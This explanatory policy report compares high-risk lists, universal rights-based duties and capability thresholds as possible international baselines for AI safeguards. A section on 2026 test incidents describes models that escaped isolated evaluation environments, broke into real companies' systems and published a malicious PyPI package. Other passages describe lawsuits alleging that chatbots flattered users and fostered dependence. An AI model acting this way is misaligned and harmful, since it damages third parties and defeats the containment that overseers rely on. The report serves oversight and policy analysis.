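None of these speakers proposed the full sequence of covering high-risk uses first and moderate-risk uses later. Bogantes Zamora came closest when she said countries should be able to sequence implementation according to their institutional capacity. But she meant that some countries would move faster than others, which is compatible with covering the uses in any order.

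Bogantes Zamora led the session with Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI. In September 2026, they proposed to the UN a "common reference baseline for safety" that would rest on human rights law. It would also draw on the OECD, G7 and UNESCO texts, the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the technical standards that engineers already use. Each country could then see which "regulatory floors" exist and choose what to build first.

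This baseline would be a useful starting text, but it isn't a high-risk baseline because it doesn't list any uses. The co-leads also want new systems independently tested against agreed capability thresholds, which is closer to the case for capability-based safeguards. The baseline is also the co-leads' own proposal. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the meeting's co-chairs saw views converging, and a safety baseline is not among them.

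### The UNECE model

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum wrote the driverless rules, has a more detailed scheme for other products that contain AI. In 2024 it issued a declaration that government agencies can sign, together with a "common regulatory arrangement" that they can use when they write their own rules. The United Nations' *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024) contains both texts. The arrangement matches the kind of check to the level of risk:

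| Risk level | Which products | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| High | Those that could directly harm health, safety or fundamental rights | An independent body assesses the product |
| Limited, or medium | Those that could affect safety | The supplier declares that the product complies |
| Low | Those that do not use personal data or influence people | None, or at most a supplier's declaration |

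The ranking tool would probably be high-risk, because it could directly affect applicants' right to fair treatment. UNECE's approach would then favour an outside assessment, whereas the AI Act lets providers assess their own hiring tools. The refund chatbot is harder to place, because it influences people, which rules out the low level, but a wrong answer about refunds doesn't affect anyone's safety, which the middle level requires. Countries that used this scheme for moderate-risk uses would need to widen the middle level to include financial loss and similar harms.

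The UNECE arrangement also covers products after they are sold. A supplier can change a product through a remote update after an inspector has approved it, so the arrangement calls for regular independent audits, recalls of products that no longer comply, and an international alert in critical cases. Agencies that adopt the arrangement signal that they accept outside assessments based on its principles, which could save a provider from repeating them in each country.

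The UNECE text says that complying with a technical standard can't prove an AI product safe, because the product may behave differently in similar conditions. It therefore recommends testing by scenario. For the ranking tool, a tester would list what could go wrong, such as marking down people with gaps in their careers. The tester would also list situations where it might happen, such as a parent returning to work, and estimate how likely and how serious each case is. They would then test the most likely and most serious cases and judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

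The scheme is voluntary. At its launch, UNECE called it a "flexible, non-binding methodology" and planned projects for particular sectors, such as medical devices, electrical appliances or toys. It gives negotiators tested terms for sorting checks, but it has not yet provided evidence that the sorting makes products safer.

### A design with two phases

Supporters could combine these pieces into a fairly short agreement. Its first list might include five uses: diagnosing patients, controlling electricity and water supplies, screening job applicants, deciding whether individuals get credit, and identifying criminal suspects from biometric data. The EU and South Korea already treat all five as serious in some form. For these uses, each country would require six safeguards: testing before release, documentation, logging, human oversight, incident reporting and a way to complain. The tests would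 cover the most likely or most harmful scenarios, and national authorities would share reports of serious incidents with other countries in the agreement.

The driverless-vehicle rules contain versions of the testing, recording and reporting duties, so several large powers have already accepted these for one use.

The agreement would also set a review date, perhaps three years after it took effect. That is close to the two and a half years the vehicle group has allowed for its amendments. Governments could start on the list at the second UN Dialogue, which CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* says will take place in New York in May 2027.

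At the review, countries would consider adding moderate-risk uses, with lighter duties. The supplier of the refund chatbot might test it on a few hundred typical questions, publish a one-page declaration with the error rate, keep a log of complaints, and name someone who can correct a wrong answer. No outside body would need to approve the chatbot first, but a regulator could ask for the test results and act against a false declaration.

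### What should trigger an extension

A review date does little good if countries can meet, disagree and take no action. Supporters therefore want a written trigger, a condition that forces countries to consider adding a use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU's test for adding a use to its high-risk list requires a risk assessment of that use. But the test admits only uses at least as risky as one already listed, so moderate-risk uses would need a lower threshold.

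A count of incidents is the obvious measure for deciding when to extend the safeguards, but it is hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and argues that these are severe underestimates. The total may rise because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists pay more attention.

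The number of incidents also depends heavily on who counts them. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used AI to search hundreds of millions of news records and grouped the reports into 54,386 incidents, about 36 times as many as the MIT tracker held. Governments would have to agree on one counting method before a threshold of, say, 500 incidents would be meaningful. The paper also tested whether AI models could assign incidents to the EU's risk levels. The model chosen for the full dataset matched the expert-reviewed labels only 54% of the time, so regulators shouldn't let such models decide which tier a use belongs in.

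News reports also miss some harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, finds that incident reporting favours sudden events that suit the courts and the media over private harms that build up slowly. An applicant rejected by software 30 times may never know there is anything to report.

These problems count against an automatic trigger, but incidents could still prompt an investigation. The agreement could, for example, require countries to assess a use if regulators in three of them confirm serious incidents, or if systems of that kind serve more than 10 million people a year. Negotiators would have to settle the numbers. The scale condition would catch widely used systems whose harms rarely reach the news, and confirmation by regulators would filter out weak reports.

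The investigation itself can start small. Mougan and colleagues propose beginning with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. For example, to test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, an evaluator might first point it to code containing a planted flaw. If the model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If it succeeds, the evaluator moves on to realistic tests that cost more. A regulator could likewise try a few hundred refund questions before ordering a study of every shop chatbot on the market.

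Finally, the agreement has to specify how governments decide whether to add a use once it has been assessed. If adding a use required unanimity, one reluctant government could block it indefinitely. A stronger rule would add the use, with its lighter duties, unless a majority voted against it and published its reasons. Governments would be less willing to sign an agreement with that rule, so negotiators might have to accept fewer members.

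### Whether a minimum becomes a maximum

Critics worry that a minimum will become the most that countries require. Once there is an international list, companies can tell every legislature that complying with it is enough, and a minister who wants more has to explain why the agreed standard is inadequate at home. The UAE adviser warned in Geneva that a single standard risked a "lowest common denominator outcome". She was partly concerned that it would hold back innovation, but the phrase also describes a standard set by the least willing government.

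Trade law could make this worse. The UNECE text quotes a World Trade Organization rule that members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. If a standards body turned the baseline into a standard that let toy makers declare their own compliance, a country that demanded outside inspections might have to defend them in a trade dispute. Members need not follow standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The rule is also part of an agreement on goods, so it matters more for toys than for an online hiring service.

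Supporters reply that the ceiling would hold back only countries that would otherwise go further. Many countries have no AI law, and even a weak minimum would be an improvement for them. The text can also state that each country may require more, as the Council of Europe's convention does. In her closing remarks in Geneva, Finlay said that a shared minimum "may not be sufficient on its own" and called it a foundation to build on. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, likewise treats the rules on automated driving as the start of a framework that will need refinement.

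The reply is convincing for countries with no rules but weaker for those that already have them. For the second group, much depends on whether the agreement sets the review date and the trigger from the start. If governments left both for later, they would have a list of high-risk uses and no obligation to consider any others.

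## The case for basic safeguards on every AI system

Supporters of universal safeguards want them to apply without waiting for a risk review. They argue that people's rights apply at every level of risk, that companies can avoid stricter rules by the way they describe a system, and that serious harm can come from a use nobody thought to list as high-risk.

Digital rights groups have argued most consistently for basic safeguards on every AI system. Some UN officials use similar language. According to the UN transcript of the July 2026 session in Geneva, the resident coordinators (the senior UN officials) in Angola, Eswatini, Costa Rica, Montenegro, and Bosnia and Herzegovina asked in a statement for "a common rights-based floor" that protects human dignity. They didn't list the duties it would include or mention risk tiers, so their request is also compatible with extra duties for high-risk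 uses.

### Rights at every level of risk

In March 2021, a month before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the digital rights group Access Now published *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021). The group objected to letting companies weigh their own operational risks against other people's rights. It said companies would have an interest in playing the risks down, and that rights must be respected "regardless of a risk level".

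A landlord might choose tenants with software that ranks applicants by how quiet and tidy it predicts they will be. This use is not on the EU's high-risk list, so the AI Act doesn't require the landlord to explain the ranking. Discrimination law still protects an applicant if the software marks her down for her foreign surname. But she will struggle to use that law if she doesn't know that software ranked her or why it ranked her last. She has the same right not to be discriminated against in every risk tier, but in the lower tiers she may lack the notice, explanation and complaint route that would help her enforce it.

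Access Now's model for AI law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR gives people rights over their data however risky the processing is, and requires risk assessments only in particular situations. While lawmakers were negotiating it, the EU's data protection authorities said that companies should respect these rights "regardless of the level of the risks", but accepted that what companies must do to comply could vary with risk. The GDPR shows that a law can combine universal rights with duties that grow with risk.

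Access Now also calls rights "non-negotiable", which goes further than the law. EU law allows limits on most rights if they pass the proportionality test that Mougan and colleagues describe, so courts weigh benefits against burdens in rights cases too. This mostly supports the case for small universal duties. Telling applicants that software ranks them would cost the landlord very little, so it is hard to argue that the burden outweighs the benefit. Proportionality is a bigger obstacle to expensive duties, such as a full study of every system's effects.

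### The academic argument over rights and risks

Leufer, who works for Access Now, argues in the law review article *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the AI Act protects human rights less effectively because it moved away from the GDPR's approach. Leufer expects the problem to spread because other countries often model their laws on the EU's.

In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) challenge the usual academic view that EU rules on AI are fundamentally about rights. They explain the rules as a product of Europe's culture, politics and history, and reject the idea that other countries should follow Europe's lead if they care about rights.

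These positions overlap more than they seem to. Leufer could agree that the AI Act is less about rights than its language suggests, and conclude that it should include more rights. Mei and Sag's argument implies that a country can take rights seriously without copying the Act. If Mei and Sag are correct, negotiators who copied a "rights-based floor" from EU law could export European political choices along with the rights.

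The Global Digital Rights Coalition is an alliance of civil society groups from richer and poorer countries that includes Access Now. In a submission to the UN Dialogue, it asked countries to agree on "fundamental safeguards" but not to make their rules uniform (Global Digital Rights Coalition, 2026). It based its demands on international human rights law and wanted them to cover "all AI technologies" throughout their life. This approach avoids making EU law the template, although countries would still have to turn broad rights into specific duties for companies.

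### The incentive to under-classify

In 2023, as the EU institutions began final negotiations on the AI Act, Access Now, the European network EDRi, Amnesty International and many other groups objected to a proposed change to Article 6. The change would let developers judge whether their own systems posed a "significant" risk. In Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, the groups warned that this would encourage larger companies to "under-classify their own AI systems". Lawmakers kept a version of the change as the Article 6(3) exemption. An academic book chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*, argues more broadly that the law leaves key regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective redress.

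The EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody knows how often companies will classify their AI systems as less risky than they are. The appliedAI Institute found many systems hard to classify, which will give companies opportunities to do this, though the EU's profiling rule leaves them less discretion over hiring tools.

Universal duties would do little to remove a provider's temptation to get its system classified as low-risk. If high-risk duties cost $100,000 and the low-risk tier costs nothing, the provider saves $100,000 by getting its system into the low-risk tier. If every system had to meet basic duties costing $3,000, the provider would still save $97,000. A smaller set of universal duties would reduce the saving even less.

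Duties that apply to every AI system could make it easier to detect systems placed in too low a risk tier. If people could complain about any system, and companies had to report serious incidents in every tier, a regulator might notice that a supposedly harmless tool kept hurting people. Under a purely tiered law, the company behind a misclassified system would not have to file the reports that might have revealed the mistake.

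Even a universal rule has to define AI, and companies could avoid the rule by staying outside the definition. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, and its partners worry that developers will use both the definition of AI and the high-risk category to escape the Act. For example, a developer might rebuild a system to follow fixed rules so that it no longer counts as AI. The groups want the definition to include relatively simple systems. This would help the rejected tenant, because a crude scoring formula can discriminate as badly as a neural network.

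### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is one that people treat as a friend or confidant. Some companies design chatbots for this, but people can also use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT this way. The EU's AI Act does not list companionship as a high-risk use, and the Commission probably cannot add it, because it can add uses only within eight areas. The Act's ban on exploiting people's age or disability might cover the worst cases, but otherwise the Act mainly requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is AI.

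US states have started suing chatbot companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), Kentucky brought the first such state lawsuit, against the company behind Character.AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Texas did so on 23 October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported.

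The main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged, helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice, and fed users' paranoia and delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent on it. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT gets teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

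OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and according to Fortune, all the incidents in the suits may predate it. The watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

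If the allegations are true, they show that a use of AI can cause grave harm without being on a list of high-risk uses. But they support some universal duties more than others. Telling these users that they were talking to software would have done little, because they generally knew that and trusted the software anyway. Incident reporting looks more useful, because it could have shown regulators a pattern before families and prosecutors went to court.

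Company reports would probably miss many cases, since a company may never learn what a user did after closing the app. At the Geneva session, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that incident reporting still tends to leave out the people who were harmed. Any universal scheme would need to accept reports from users and their families as well as companies.

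Supporters of tiers can point out that the eight states are using ordinary consumer protection law, which applies without any list of high-risk AI uses. But the states can sue under that law only after people have been hurt, and their cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. The law might be harder to use against a company that made no promises about safety.

### Which duties would be universal

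The groups' statements don't match exactly, but four duties come up repeatedly in this debate:

- *Notice.* People should know when AI affects them and be able to ask how.
- *A responsible party.* A named company or public body should answer for the system.
- *A complaint route.* Anyone whose rights a system has violated should be able to complain to an authority and get a remedy.
- *Incident reporting.* Serious harm should reach a regulator, whatever kind of system caused it.

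The 2023 joint statement calls for the notice and complaint duties without limiting them to high-risk systems. In Geneva, a speaker for India's Center for Responsible AI asked for structured incident reporting and clear responsibilities for everyone from developers to the organisations that use AI.

The same groups would still scale other duties:

| Measure | Every system | Only some systems |
|---|---|---|
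| Access for disabled people | Yes, in the 2023 statement | |
| Human rights impact assessment | Yes, in Access Now's 2021 proposal | High-risk systems, in the 2023 statement |
| Entry in a public database | | High-risk systems, and all systems in the public sphere |
| Ban | | Uses that are incompatible with human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance |

The main disagreement is over the impact assessment. In 2021 Access Now wanted developers or deployers to prove that every application, in every field, did not violate human rights. The level of risk would then help decide what happened next. In 2023 Access Now helped draft a joint statement that called for an assessment only before each use of a high-risk system. In its 2026 submission, the coalition again asks for human rights checks throughout the life of AI technologies and applications. Requiring an assessment for every system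 would turn a fairly light set of universal safeguards into a demanding one.

These groups haven't rejected risk tiers altogether. In 2021 a coalition that included Access Now asked the EU for a way to update every risk category and for more duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, according to Scoop's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*. The Global Digital Rights Coalition wants standards for moratoria on high-risk systems. Both positions depend on someone deciding which systems are high-risk.

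In practice, the two camps differ mainly over what happens below the high-risk tier, and when, though a government could adopt both proposals. Under the two-phase design, the shop might have to run a short test on its refund chatbot and publish the error rate after a review several years from now. The four universal duties would never require the test, but from the first day customers would know that they were talking to AI, who was responsible for it and where to complain.

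### The burden on small developers

Critics object that duties on every AI system would mostly produce paperwork. Read literally, "every system" includes spam filters, spell-checkers and the computer opponents in video games. If all of these carried notices, people would stop reading them, including a notice telling a tenant why she lost a flat. The work would also be harder for small developers, who have less money and fewer staff. Bangladesh's delegate in Geneva asked for risk-based rules partly so that start-ups in developing countries could build trustworthy AI "without undue regulatory hurdles".

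Supporters reply that the set of safeguards required of every system is small and that most of the work arises only when something goes wrong. A one-person company might write a one-sentence notice, publish a name and an email address, and never have an incident to report. In EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, 60 civil society groups, public authorities and individuals made a similar point about existing rules. They opposed cuts to the AI Act's transparency requirements, which they said would bring companies only "negligible benefits".

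This reply works for the four duties but not for a human rights impact assessment of every application. A free app with a million users could also receive far more complaints than one developer can answer. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), a summary of a meeting in Geneva, reports that participants agreed that companies of any size must respect human rights, but that their capacity to do so varies widely. Participants suggested that large technology companies share testing resources and expertise with smaller ones, and that governments support free tools for checking AI systems.

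Lawmakers could also limit the duties to systems that deal with people directly or help make decisions about them. That would exclude a spell-checker but cover tenant-ranking software. It would still require deciding which systems are covered, but it is easier to tell whether a system affects a decision about a person than to judge how risky it is.

Universal duties might reduce the pressure to classify systems as high-risk. When the Commission was planning the AI Act, some critics feared that too many systems would be classified this way and wanted the category to be "the exception rather than the rule". Access Now answered that the point of classification was to protect rights, however many systems that involved. If people had basic protection everywhere, regulators would have less reason to put a borderline use in the high-risk tier just to give people a way to complain.

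Governments would also have to pay for some of this, because complaints and incident reports are useless if nobody reads them. The five resident coordinators who requested a rights-based floor also called for regulators, judges and civil servants who are equipped to oversee AI. Oversight is a problem even in the EU, where an open letter that EDRi (2026) published in April warned that the planned changes to the AI Act would seriously weaken the powers of the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. If a country with no such body adopted all four duties, the rejected tenant would still have nowhere to send her complaint.

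## The case for tying safeguards to what a model can do

High-risk lists and universal duties both begin when somebody sells or uses a system. Supporters of capability-based safeguards think that is too late. They argue that the gravest dangers come from what a model can do, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and that it can do these things whatever its provider says it is for. They would put the strictest duties on the companies that train the most capable models.

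The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, an annual review of the evidence by hundreds of experts, said in Geneva in July 2026 that models are becoming useful scientific advisers and may make attacks with biological weapons easier, according to the United Nations transcript. The writer also said that AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal with little supervision, are harder to correct or stop when they misbehave.

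### What a list of uses leaves out

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind country A's hiring tool, can serve thousands of uses at once. Every product built on the model may inherit its dangerous flaws, but regulators who work from a list would examine the products one at a time and skip those in the lower tiers.

People also use models for purposes that no provider would put in its instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts to use its Claude models for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Because the EU classifies systems by their intended purpose, none of this misuse would move an ordinary chatbot into a higher tier.

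A model can do harm before anyone puts it to use, while its developer is still testing it. This happened several times in 2026.

### The break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic searched its own records in response. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in three incidents across 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

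All four occurred in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The testers also ran the models without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions, because they wanted to measure the models' full ability.

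- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
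- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it concluded instead that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

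Rules tiered by application would have required almost nothing here, because nobody was using the models for hiring, policing or anything else on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The AI Act also excludes testing and development before release, except for trials in real-world conditions, which it defines as trials of a system for its intended purpose. The internal research model is the clearest example, because it had no customer, deployer or product for a tier to cover.

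A universal duty to report incidents might have applied in principle, but people can only report incidents they notice. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August. When the company tried to contact the three organisations in its first report, it reached only two, and neither had detected the intrusion.

A capability rule could have applied before the tests began. It might have required the developer of any model above a set level of hacking skill to check every route to the internet before a test, watch the logs live, and tell the model which systems were out of bounds. Anthropic says these steps could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. But isolation can't be the only requirement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a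 separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

### The EU's compute threshold

A capability threshold could rest on a test, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help, but the computing power used to train the model is easier to measure. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks.

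Developers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would take about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold, although the two models might be almost equally capable. But a developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it knows early which duties to expect.

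Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties in the EU, mainly to document the model and have a copyright policy. Providers above the line must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises. For a new model, the safety part of the code works roughly like this:

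1. The developer writes a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached, and sets points at which it will test the model.
2. It identifies possible dangers, such as a serious cyberattack, and tests the model for them.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for anything the tests missed. It continues development or releases the model only if the answer is yes.
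4. It sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office before release.
5. It monitors the released model and reports serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, more than a year before the high-risk duties for hiring tools begin. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

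Unlike an application tier, the code covers risks during development. It is less clear how far the Act covers a model that its developer never releases, because the Act's exclusion for testing applies to models as well as systems. Each developer also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could test equally capable models and accept different levels of risk.

### The Call for Control

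Several governments have asked for stronger rules on frontier models since the break-ins. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies with arms manufacturers, saying in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that the government would have stepped in if three heads of defence companies had announced they were losing control of their products.

On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems. It makes separate requests of companies, governments and the UN's members:

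- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
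- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, on behalf of the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom were not among the first signatories. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* notes that France was not among them either.

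The request for an institution comes closest to a capability-based baseline, but the text doesn't define a threshold or specify what states would do once they had convened. The request for testing would not have prevented the Claude break-ins, because they happened during that kind of test.

Some supporters of capability rules wanted much more. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' appeals but asked every country to license AI systems before development as well as before release. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, also wanted executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and companies to be banned from selling in countries whose basic safety requirements they can't meet. The same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

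### The Paris Declaration

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the next attempt on 9 November, and this time companies signed too. The Élysée calls the text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over increasingly autonomous models. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

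Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they know about. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to secure channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Everyone commits to sharing information and early warnings, but they see value only in "exploring" whether this needs a new cooperation mechanism.

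The commitment on shutdown is more relevant to the break-ins than anything in the September appeal, because it covers unreleased models. But a shutdown switch helps only if someone is monitoring the model. Anthropic could presumably have stopped its test runs at any time if it had known what was happening in them.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version, published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian version also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The Dutch version leaves out Sakana AI.

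| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nine on the Dutch list |
| Companies | None | Nine or ten, depending on the list |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Common methods, with independent evaluation where appropriate |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Rapid alerts and shared information |
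| Capability thresholds | A possible new institution would convene states | None |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers build it in, including for training and internal use |
| Legal force | None | None |

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris text lacked teeth, and notes that the text contains no shared risk limits. The signatories do promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires very little of them in a country without such standards.

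The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, wrote that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The missing signatures matter more for a rule about models than for a rule about hiring tools. Bogantes Zamora told the Geneva session that US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so about 88% came from two countries whose governments have not signed the Paris text. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly make up for this on the American side, but no Chinese company is on either list.

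### Stricter standards for more autonomous agents

In Geneva, a speaker from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, said that safety standards should become stronger as agents become more autonomous, and compared this with the levels of automated driving. At level 0 a person does all the driving, at level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, and at level 5 the car can drive anywhere by itself. The speaker thought such standards were most urgent for agents in safety-critical industries such as finance, energy and food.

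The hiring tool could move up a scale like this without any change to the model. At a low level it might summarise CVs for a recruiter. At a higher level it would rank the candidates, and near the top it would reject people and book interviews by itself. The Claude test runs would also be near the top, since each involved 10 to 34 hours of work without human intervention.

Autonomy is a useful addition to a compute threshold, because the threshold stays the same however much freedom a company gives its agent. But the levels of driving automation describe how the work is divided between person and machine, not how safe the car is. Similarly, a fairly autonomous agent that can only reorder printer paper needs fewer safeguards than a closely supervised one with access to a power grid. Regulators would have to consider what an agent has access to as well as how independently it works.

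The Concordia speaker cited the Singapore Consensus, which 100 experts worked on in May 2026 and which sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Workable tools exist for giving an agent only the permissions it needs and for tracing its identity, but how to govern many interacting agents is still a research question.

### How well anyone can measure capability

Critics of capability thresholds doubt that companies or regulators can measure dangerous abilities reliably. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), an independent evaluator with access to some of the company's non-public material, said in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A developer and a well-informed outsider could therefore disagree about whether the evidence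 was good enough, though this doesn't mean that the risk was high.

The break-ins also show that similarly capable models can behave differently. The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, so a test of hacking skill would have put them in the same tier. But the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while Mythos 5 carried on. It may have stopped only by luck, because it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

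A threshold could also be too high. The models in Anthropic's first report gained access through weak passwords and other basic weaknesses, so a rule covering only models that can discover new software flaws might have missed some of them.

Supporters can answer that uncertainty is a reason for caution, and that the EU code already requires a safety margin. Compute is easier to measure but only a rough guide to ability. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute threshold will eventually exclude models as dangerous as those it once covered. The Commission can change the threshold, but someone has to keep checking whether it is still appropriate.

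A member of the UN's scientific panel on AI made a different criticism in Geneva, saying that evaluators should look at whole systems, including a model's tools, surroundings and users. Anthropic's findings support this. The filters against hacking on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth, so a model can be much more dangerous on an unprotected test machine than in a finished product.

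### Everyday harm from weak systems

A capability threshold doesn't cover simple software put to a sensitive use. Suppose the company in country A replaced its general-purpose model with a formula that scores applicants on 50 features of their CVs. By the same rule of thumb, training the formula with 100 passes through 100,000 old applications would take about 3 × 10⁹ operations. That is less than a quadrillionth of the EU's threshold, yet the formula could still mark down every parent who had taken time off work.

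Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a group that helps people document human rights abuses on video, told the Geneva session that people discussing safety instinctively turn to catastrophic risk, while "the most widely distributed harm is already here". His examples included faked scenes from war zones and sexual images of women and girls made without their consent. Many such fakes don't require a frontier model, so a baseline that covered only the most capable models would not help most of these victims.

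### Combining the two kinds of duty

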